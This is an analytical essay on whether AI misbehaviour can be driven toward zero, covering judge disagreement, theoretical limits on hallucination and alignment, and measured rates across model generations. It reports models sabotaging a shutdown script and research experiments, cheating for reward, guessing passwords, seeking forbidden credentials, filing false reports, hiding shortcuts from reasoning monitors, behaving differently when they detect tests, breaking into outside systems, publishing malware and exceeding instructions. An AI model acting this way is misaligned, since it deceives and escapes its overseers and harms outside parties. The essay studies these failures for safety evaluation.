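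Developers do carry over their tests and much of their training data, and they can carry over faults too. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175%, and that two thirds came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5% of responses. The training for that personality had accidentally rewarded creature metaphors, and the habit then spread to other responses. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that reinforcement learning "does not guarantee that learned behaviors stay neatly scoped".

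OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had that personality. This habit is harmless, but a worse one could pass from one model to the next in the same way.

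Because developers replace AI models frequently, the number of faults is more likely in AI than in software to settle at a level where new faults offset the ones removed. If each new model keeps 30% of its predecessor's faults and adds seven of its own, the number settles at ten. It would fall if developers kept a model in service longer and only corrected it, or if they got better at checking new ones. Kinne, whose company develops a way of detecting gradual changes in AI systems, argues in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (2026) that organizations validate a system once and then assume it stays reliable, although every later update may have changed it.

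People also give models harder work as the models improve. Suppose an agent goes wrong once in 1,000 steps and its tasks take 100 steps. It will go wrong in about 9.5% of tasks. If its successor goes wrong once in 10,000 steps but people give it tasks of 1,000 steps, the figure is again about 9.5%. If the successor repeated the old tasks, its failure rate would be nearly ten times lower, at about 1%.

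Changes in use can also raise the failure rates of ordinary programs, as happened with the reactor software, but those changes need not result from the program becoming more reliable. With AI, higher reliability is one reason people hand over longer and riskier tasks, so a failure rate that stays flat in use may partly reflect their choice to assign harder work. New settings also bring new kinds of failure. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but a broad search of simulated deployments found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

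### Disagreement about what counts

Anyone can check whether Excel multiplied correctly, but it is often debatable whether a model has broken a rule about honesty or respect. Disagreement alone can keep the measured rate of misbehavior above zero. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote hundreds of thousands of requests that force a choice between two values. They then had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time.

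If two judges agree on 70% of verdicts, a single judge's errors could make a model that never broke a rule appear to break one in about 18% of cases. This assumes that every answer either complies or doesn't, and that each judge independently gets the verdict wrong with probability e. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.7, which makes e about 0.18. A majority vote of three judges would lower the apparent rate to about 9%. Real judges probably disagree mostly about particular unclear rules, so adding more of them would help less than the calculation suggests.

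The choice of voting rule mattered even more in the actual data. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most from one another, the judges faulted all five models 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. In some of these cases, the rules contradicted each other, so any answer would break one of them. No amount of training can lower that part of the rate, but the developer can remove it by rewriting the rules.

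Unclear instructions can also cause what looks like misbehavior. Graham and colleagues recount an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of problems, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers found that the resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that rescoring the same answers with a different judge or cutoff can shift a misalignment rate substantially. Their benchmark scores eight kinds of misbehavior separately, on 3,202 test items. Models with similar overall rates misbehaved in very different ways, so an unchanged overall rate might hide one problem disappearing while another grows.

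### Whether misalignment is a kind of bug

Some engineers treat most misalignment as ordinary bugs, and many known cases support this view. OpenAI traced the goblins to a faulty reward and removed it, much as a programmer would trace a crash. The shutdown experiment had an ambiguous specification. Other machines have similar problems. A stationary delivery robot once kept a wheelchair user from getting off a street crossing because nobody had thought to specify that a robot standing still can be dangerous. If misalignment consists of such oversights, developers can expect it to decline as software failures do, with whole classes of failures sometimes disappearing at once.

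The opposing view is that a model pursuing a wrong goal differs from a buggy program in ways that undermine this expectation. A capable model with a goal its developers would reject has a reason to behave well whenever it might be under test and to misbehave only when it could succeed, whereas a bug does not respond to attempts to find it. Greater capability, which tends to remove ordinary mistakes, would make such a model more dangerous. RobertM complains that *The Hot Mess of AI* largely rules out this possibility by assumption. One of the paper's authors replied that it does not, because a deceptive model would consistently produce the same unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. Such failures do fit the definition of bias, but the measurement would detect them only if the model misbehaved during the test.

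The evidence so far favors the first view for most observed misbehavior. The fine-tuned models that contradict themselves about who they are look more like damaged software than like schemers. But misbehavior that ordinary tests miss is not hard to create. Betley and colleagues trained models that became misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. Domingues and colleagues cite attempts to remove misalignment that only hid it, so the models passed standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

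Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model has no hidden goal, and the model then passes 10,000 tests. If a model with such a goal would reveal it once in 1,000 tests, the developer can now be more than 99.999% confident. If such a model would never reveal the goal under test, the developer should still be 90% confident, however many tests the model passes.

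## Mathematical results that set a lower limit on AI errors

Some people conclude from theorems, rather than from comparisons with mature software, that AI models will always misbehave. These theorems could show that misbehavior is irreducible in the strongest sense if real models met their conditions. But many of them prove only that a model must fail on some input, which might happen once a century. As Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the important question is how often a model has to fail.

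### Why a long input can bring out a rare behavior

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved: P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. Here P₋ is the ill-behaved source, and α is its weight before the model has read any input. The split assumes little, because models learn from many kinds of writing, which anyone can sort into two groups. Training against bad behavior makes α small.

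The weights on the two sources change with the input. Suppose the ill-behaved source starts with a weight α of one in a million, and each sentence of the input is ten times as probable under that source as under the other. After six sentences the odds are even, and after nine they are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the ill-behaved source. If further training cuts α to one in a billion, the behavior becomes a thousand times rarer without such an input, but three more sentences cancel the improvement. The input length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so some finite input is enough to make the ill-behaved source dominate unless α is exactly zero. Generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one doesn't change this much, because the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

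The theorem needs two stronger assumptions. The sources must differ by at least a fixed average amount per sentence, however long the text is, and the ill-behaved source must keep behaving badly after every possible input. A model that reliably recovered partway through a bad conversation would violate the second assumption. In experiments with Llama 2, an open model from 2023, behavior deteriorated with longer inputs roughly as the theory predicts. But nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a separately fine-tuned model for the ill-behaved source.

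Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem limits only the length of an input. The failure rate also depends on how often such inputs occur in use, and the theorem sets no lower limit on that frequency. If only attackers write such inputs, the failures are what Shah and colleagues call misuse. The result is a good reason to expect that determined attackers will keep getting past a model protected by its training alone, but a poor reason to expect misbehavior toward ordinary users.

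### What reweighting leaves behind

Whether α can reach zero depends on how developers train the model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a goal that many training methods share, which is to raise the average reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ sets how strongly the model is kept near its starting point, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An exponential is never zero, so any answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards.

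That does not set a lower limit, however. Suppose bad answers start with a probability of 10% and earn 10 points less reward than the others. With λ = 1, training reduces their probability to about 5 in a million, and with λ = 0.5 to about 2 in 10 billion. But real rewards only approximate what people want. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage from errors in the reward can grow exponentially as λ shrinks, so a developer who lowers λ to suppress bad answers that the reward penalizes may also increase the probability of bad answers that it wrongly rewards.

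The paper's main theorem gives the exact maximum gain in reward for a given λ, but nobody has a general way to convert reward into a rate of misbehavior. In the paper's tests, three widely used training methods fell well short of this maximum, so present methods can still be improved.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) report that harmful outputs leveled off above zero as they strengthened the filters around several models. However, they identified harm partly by keywords, so the plateau may reflect the limits of their measurement.

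### Facts that appear only once

The best-known lower bound on an actual error rate concerns false statements, or "hallucinations". It uses a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, which takes a set of observations and estimates the probability that the next one will be something new.

If a fact has probability p of appearing in each observation, the chance that it is absent from the first n observations and appears in the next is p(1 − p)^n. Summing this over all facts gives the probability that the next observation is new. The expected share of the n observations whose fact appears exactly once is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost the same, so the observed share is a good estimate of that probability. The failure rate of a program after t tests is nearly the same sum, with faults in place of facts, because in both cases the remaining errors come from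 things too rare to have appeared yet.

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Two hundred are about people mentioned only once, and the other 800 are about 100 celebrities mentioned eight times each. Because 20% of the statements are one-offs, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people missing from the collection. A model that imitates the source will give dates for such people just as often, but it has to guess them, and 364 guesses in 365 are wrong. About 19.9% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, even though everything it learned from was true. The one-off statements are used to estimate how many other facts the model never saw, and the model may still get the one-offs themselves right.

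The argument requires the model to be *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala require roughly that the statements it produces with a given probability make up, as a group, the same share of its output as of real text. A calibrated model can't write only about celebrities, because it would mention them more often than real text does. Pre-training rewards accurate prediction of text, which pushes models toward calibration.

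The 20% is an approximation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theorem to models that answer questions and to training data in which some answers are "I don't know". With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-offs, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. For birthdays m is 364. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% after a million examples, 18.0% after 100 million and 19.3% after 10 billion. After 100,000 examples the result is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If δ is 0.05, each positive figure falls by five percentage points.

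The earlier version subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that comes to 82 percentage points, which makes the limit useless. It works only where possible falsehoods vastly outnumber true facts, as with who ate what for lunch, where and why.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Repeating about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their false statements, as the theory predicts.

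The bound does not cover every kind of falsehood. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or to invent references to books and articles, since real ones usually appear in several places. Those errors need other explanations, such as the model being too small to store all of its training data.

### When the error depends on the kind of model

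Kalai and colleagues derive the birthday result from a broader theorem that applies to any definition of error. They turn a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, then test the classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Apart from small corrections, a calibrated model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's. No classifier can identify the correct birthday of someone absent from its training data, so a calibrated model must make such errors too.

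Some errors come instead from the design of the model. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model can use only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. This limit still applies to trigram models, but later models can use the whole sentence. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten out of ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably.

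The theorem allows anything to count as an error, so errors can include misbehavior. It would then give a high minimum error rate only for rules that are as hard to learn from examples as strangers' birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, list politeness with spelling and grammar among the patterns that models can learn, for which error rates are low. But training text contains plenty of rudeness, and a model that imitated it would be rude about as often. Developers use post-training to change such behavior, and the theorem doesn't limit how much they can change it.

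### Declining to answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pre-training. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so the bound would not apply to it.

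Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know" when they are unsure, but the usual scoring of tests discourages this. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a model can only gain by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of the answers o4-mini gave were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer.

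Kalai and colleagues also tested a remedy on four models released in 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. The rate of false statements therefore depends partly on how readily a model answers. If a model's confidence is accurate and it answers only when at least 90% sure, at most 10% of its answers will be wrong on average. These models were too confident for that limit to hold. When the instructions penalized errors heavily, equivalent to losing three or nine points for a wrong answer and gaining one for a right answer, all four scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if they had never answered.

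*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can avoid every error by never answering, though such a system would be useless. The paper instead examines how many inputs a system can answer with a guarantee of never being wrong. A limit on that number is a limit on how useful an error-free system can be, which may matter to a developer as much as the error rate.

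Another family of proofs uses a *diagonal argument*, which defines the truth so that the first model on a list of all possible models is wrong about question 1, the second about question 2, and so on. Every model then makes at least one error, but one error among infinitely many questions implies very little about the error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that a suitable algorithm and enough good data can make the probability of a false statement negligible, even though some errors remain possible. The proof does not establish that anyone could realistically collect the data, but it does rule out the diagonal argument as evidence of a lower limit on the error rate.

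### Irreducible loss

The formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training data, known as scaling laws, contain a term that sounds like exactly the floor in question. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is now the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and researchers fit the other constants to models they have already trained. L is the *loss*, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero and the loss approaches E, the *irreducible loss*.

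E measures how unpredictable text is. Suppose half the replies in a collection begin with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and a model has to predict the first word. The best possible model, whatever its size, gives each a probability of 50% and has a loss of log 2, or one bit, even though neither greeting is an error. If the collection were instead one insult repeated a million times, a model that learned it perfectly would have zero loss but would answer everyone with that insult.

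Kalai and colleagues show formally that a model that exactly matched error-free training text would never produce an error, even though its loss would still equal the unpredictability of that text. In post-training, developers often train models to maximize rewards instead of predicting text, so a lower limit on the prediction loss does not limit what they are trying to improve at that stage.

### Proofs that nobody can verify alignment

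Many recent impossibility theorems concern whether anyone can check that a model is aligned. The basic argument starts with any program Q and a new program that runs Q to the end and then does something forbidden. The new program misbehaves only if Q finishes. A checker that worked on every program would therefore reveal whether Q finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every Q.

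Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews several newer results of this kind. In one, Agarwal proves that checking a nontrivial alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. For simpler networks the problem is NP-hard, so the worst cases would probably take impossibly long to check. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify a system over an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann acknowledges that these worst-case results do not make every model hard to check, but argues that the worst case is what matters to someone who wants a general guarantee.

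*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a fair argument about guarantees, but it doesn't follow that the models misbehave, because a system can be perfectly aligned even if nobody can prove it. The paper counts a system as unaligned if it breaks a condition on a single input, so a model that fails once in the lifetime of the universe is in the same class as one that fails every day.

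The same basic theorem applies to ordinary software, yet CompCert's developers proved that their compiler translates correctly, because they had to prove this only about one program they had designed for the purpose, not about every possible program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system has a desired property, but that developers can build an unlimited number of systems guaranteed to have it by combining parts already proved to have it. Nobody has yet proved anything this broad about the parts of a large language model.

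Better information can also remove an obstacle to reducing errors. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that software cannot learn to detect false statements from correct examples alone, but can if experts also supply labeled false ones. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers feedback that is biased on a fixed part of a model's inputs. If developers can ask the people giving feedback only a limited number of questions, a training method may be unable to tell the intended goal from a wrong one, leaving a gap between what the model learns and what people wanted. A source that identifies which inputs receive biased feedback removes this obstacle, because developers can then focus their questions on those inputs.

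### Which results bound misbehavior

| Result | What it limits | Comparable with an observed failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Misbehavior, through the length of input that brings it out | No, unless someone knows how often such inputs occur |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Gain in average reward | No |
| Kalai and Vempala, Kalai and colleagues | False statements by calibrated models | Yes, given the share of one-off facts and the calibration error |
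| Diagonal arguments | Existence of at least one factual error | No |
| Irreducible loss | Prediction of text | No, only with a measured loss |
| Undecidability theorems | Verification of alignment | No |
| *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* | Learning the intended goal from biased feedback | Perhaps, if someone measured the bias and its effect on behavior |

Only the bound on false statements gives a percentage that researchers could readily test. They would count the facts of some kind that appear only once in a model's training data, then question the base model about facts of that kind in the same proportions as in the data. Testing the finished product would not check the bound fairly, because the product may decline to answer or look the facts up.

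Even a successful test would mostly concern mistakes rather than misbehavior. A confident guess can also be misbehavior if the developer's rules require the model to admit uncertainty, but the model can then comply by saying it doesn't know. None of these theorems sets a minimum rate above zero for misbehavior in ordinary use by models after post-training. A developer whose measured rate has leveled off at 1% therefore can't cite them as proof that a lower rate is impossible.

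## How measured AI misbehavior rates have moved

No theorem sets a minimum rate of misbehavior in ordinary use, so the case for such a minimum has to rest on measurements. Developers and outside researchers have compared several kinds of misbehavior across successive models, most of them Anthropic's. Many rates fell steeply, but few tests stayed the same for more than three or four models, and some 2026 results showed increases.

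### Broken rules

Independent researchers recorded one of the steepest declines. They split Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, into 205 testable rules. For each rule, Claude Opus 4.5 invented a scenario and played the other parts in it for up to 30 turns, trying to provoke a violation. After every transcript was scored automatically, Claude reviewed the suspicious ones to confirm that the tested model had broken a rule. Claude Sonnet 4 broke a rule in 15% of tests, Sonnet 4.5 in 7.3% and Sonnet 4.6 in 2.0%. With one test per rule, that is about 31, 15 and 4 violations, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

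The researchers also tested OpenAI's models against the Model Spec, using scenarios generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o broke a rule in 11.7% of tests, GPT-5 in 5.1% and GPT-5.2 in 2.5%, though elsewhere the researchers give 3.0% and 1.5% for the last two. The percentages imply about 197 tests per model, or about ten violations for GPT-5 and five for GPT-5.2. Chance could easily account for that difference. The amount of reasoning made a larger difference. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 7.1% of tests, more than GPT-5 did.

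GPT-4o's 11.7% is far below its 28% in Guo and Wolfe's test and its 70.7% in Rhodes and Singer's, so a single rate means little by itself. Comparing models on the same test is more informative, but the result still depends on which rules the test uses. GPT-5.2 broke Anthropic's rules in 15.0% of tests, as often as the much older Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 broke OpenAI's in 5.6%. Some of these violations occur because the rulebooks disagree, for example about whether a model may reveal a company's instructions. The rest suggest that each developer has trained its models toward its own rules, and that the improvement may not fully carry over to situations those rules don't mention.

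Older Claude models had written code for attacking industrial systems and given in to repeated pressure, but none of the newest models, the 4.6 generation, did either. In four of its seven violations, Opus 4.6 denied being an AI because the company deploying it had told it to play a human. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude must not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, but it should also follow most instructions from the companies that deploy it. Clearer rules might remove many of these failures, as with the contradictions that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found in the Model Spec.

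### Destructive actions, and a change of test

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card*, a long report on the tests they ran beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes a new test of destructive actions. The model takes over a half-finished job that is hard to complete without damaging something. It works in a simulated computer system, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs.

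*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that the total failure rate on this test fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These totals include runs in which the model was merely ineffective, for instance because it gave up before looking for a safe solution. Such runs account for 0.5 of Mythos Preview's 0.8 percentage points, leaving 0.3% for other failures. Anthropic's description of the test doesn't give the number of runs. If the percentages are simple shares of runs, there were at least 364, the smallest number that could produce all three of Mythos Preview's rounded figures. With 364 runs, the 0.3% would be a single run.

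The series then stops because Anthropic changed the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5, released in June, uses real coding sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive without permission. Anthropic cut off each session just before the destructive action and let several models continue for up to eight actions, while Opus 4.7 simulated the computer's responses and judged the results. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally likely to act destructively, and both were more likely to do so than Opus 4.8. When Mythos 5 acted destructively, the damage tended to spread further, for example to a shared database instead of the user's own files. Anthropic calls this an apparent regression but notes that it flags only 1–2% of sessions as destructive.

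Anthropic's broadest measure also stopped improving steadily in 2026. In its automated audit, one model tests another in many simulated situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts on a ten-point scale. In the June audit, which ran about 2,900 sessions per model, Mythos 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports about 4,100 sessions per model, with Mythos 5 as the judge. Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. These scores are averages over deliberately unusual scenarios, so they don't measure how often a model misbehaves in deployment. They do show small changes in both directions after the large gains of the preceding year.

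### Seven rates for one model

Some of the better-controlled figures come from automatic classifiers run on reinforcement learning episodes. According to Anthropic, every Claude model from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 (Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards) obtained reward by cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes in a large family of coding tasks, compared with about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. Another classifier detects final reports that clearly contradict what the model did. On a fixed set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, 0.16% to 0.30% for more recent models and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

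Of the AI misbehavior rates measured, the rate of false reports comes closest to dropping and then leveling off. Either a floor or a slow decline would produce that shape. The classifier also detects only clear-cut cases, so nobody knows how the number of subtler false reports has changed.

The September figures also show how much a rate depends on where people look for the behavior. All the rates below are for Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1, which has the same weights.

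| Behavior | Where Anthropic counted it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction to finish a job | Internal use | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Cheating that earned a reward | Coding tasks in training | About 0.06% |
| A report that contradicts the model's actions | Fixed set of training tasks | 0.18% |
| Seeking or using forbidden credentials | All training tasks | 0.43% |
| Gaming the task | New computer-use tasks | About 15% |
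| Trying to cheat, successfully or not | Training tasks shared with recent models | About 20% |
| Guessing a password | Computer-use tasks with a login screen and no password | 100% |

The 100% rate was caused by a small fraction of training tasks that showed the model a login screen without supplying a password, so guessing "admin" earned a reward. All the production Claude models that Anthropic tested do the same when they encounter such a screen elsewhere. Anthropic's review found that about half of its computer-use training environments rewarded some form of cheating or left an opening for it, and the company temporarily removed them from future training. This looks much more like an ordinary, fixable fault than a limit on what training can achieve.

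### Covert actions

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) measured how one training method changed the rate of covert actions in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained the models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. They then ran 26 tests unlike the training examples, in which a model could, for instance, secretly withhold information. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Because the tests and the underlying models stayed the same, the training very probably caused the fall, which is harder to establish by comparing a series of releases. More determined searching turned up further misbehavior.

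*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 12 newer models in a simulated AI laboratory, where each model was a research agent that had objected to an experiment. A GPT-5.5 judge classified 20 runs per model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one. The other ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did nothing covert in 200 runs, but many of them halted or altered the experiment without permission and told the team they had done so.

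Opus 4.5 intervened openly in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a trend. They developed the scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, until something interesting happened. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody searched for a version that would lead it to intervene, and 20 runs are too few to rank models.

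One rate that clearly rose is how often models continue sabotage already under way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave models the record of a session in which they appeared to have begun sabotaging AI safety research. In results Anthropic published in June, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In the institute's other tests, where no sabotage had begun, Mythos 5 never started any. In a similar test by an outside group, included in April's system card, a late pre-release version of Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases. The difference between 7% and 2% for nearly the same model may come from the final stage of training or from changes to the test.

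### Whether the model knows it is a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it does in deployment, so a measured misbehavior rate can fall because models have become better at recognizing tests, even if their behavior has not improved. Schoen and colleagues found evidence of this. Their models' reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test, and covert actions became rarer when experiments raised this awareness and more common when they lowered it. Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement they reported. After reviewing Anthropic's report on the risks from Opus 4.6, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, recommended deeper study of the problem and suspected that some misbehavior remained undetected.

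Counting how often models mention being tested does not show how well they can recognize a test. After the UK AI Security Institute made its scenarios more realistic, Mythos 5 never mentioned the possibility of being tested in the main set of tests. But when the institute showed the model pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one imitation, and asked which was which, Mythos 5 chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Mythos Preview and 50% for guessing.

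Anthropic therefore also has an investigator examine each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity. A judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. By this measure, awareness of being tested shaped behavior in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how the awareness changed what the model did.

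Because of that omission, the true rate could fall anywhere in a wide range. Suppose an audit finds violations in 1% of transcripts, and in another 43% the model committed none because it recognized the test. If it would otherwise have committed violations in those transcripts at the same rate as in the rest, the true rate is 1% divided by 0.57, or about 1.8%. But models may recognize a test mainly when the scenario contains an obvious temptation. In the extreme case, where the model would have committed a violation in every one of the 43%, the true rate is 44%.

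Test awareness can also raise measured misbehavior, because a model that believes a situation is simulated may do things it would not do in a real one. When Fable 5 ran a simulated vending business for Andon Labs, a testing company, it reasoned at one point that it could skip paying a customer because customers were only part of the simulation. It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then did it anyway, describing it as "market stabilization". Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model to sabotage the laboratory experiment regularly, also suspected a test most often. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced that suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it didn't, a difference too small to mean much. Test awareness therefore makes measured rates less trustworthy, but it doesn't establish that they are too low.

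### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Many of these measurements rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, because that text often reveals what the model is trying to do. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a case that shows how this can fail. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally active on the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement, if there was any.

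The model had in effect learned to satisfy the measurement. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same mistake happened at Anthropic, which reports that a training error put some pressure on the written reasoning of Mythos Preview and other recent models. Anthropic still found Mythos Preview's reasoning readable and generally predictive of its behavior, so the effect may have been small. But the error weakens any comparison between those models and earlier ones that depends on reading their reasoning.

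### Incidents outside the tests

Several serious failures became known between July and October 2026. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic then searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model was told it had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software that was installed on real computers. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

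Anthropic attributes its four cases to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to a biased reading of the evidence, in which the model kept finding reasons to believe that the real internet was a simulation. Earlier tests had shown milder forms of the same behavior. Mythos Preview had searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, and Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing. But Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed anything this severe. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds.

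An overall misbehavior rate can be very low even when misbehavior is common in a particular situation. The four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts, or about one such run in 69 million. But when Anthropic simulated the situation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. In the sum of u(x) × p(x), the overall rate was low almost entirely because u(x), the frequency of the situation, was low. A test that draws its scenarios from typical use can miss such a problem completely, and the problem can become common in a week when the situation arises more often.

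The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions in about 30% of the simulated runs, an improvement on an unchanged test. But the models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

The same incidents exposed a weakness in the scoring. Anthropic ran its newest monitors for sabotage and recklessness, which read a model's reasoning, on the three incidents it had studied closely. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitors also treated the situation as one. Any misbehavior rate based on these monitors would have counted the worst incident as good behavior. Other safeguards, including monitors that can block an action as it happens, caught this incident.

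### Rarer but graver

Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model by almost every measure and probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, uses methods that are harder for people to follow, and works with less supervision because it usually does well. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview caused a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one incident, a version told to stop a single job shut down every other user's similar jobs, despite a warning to be careful.

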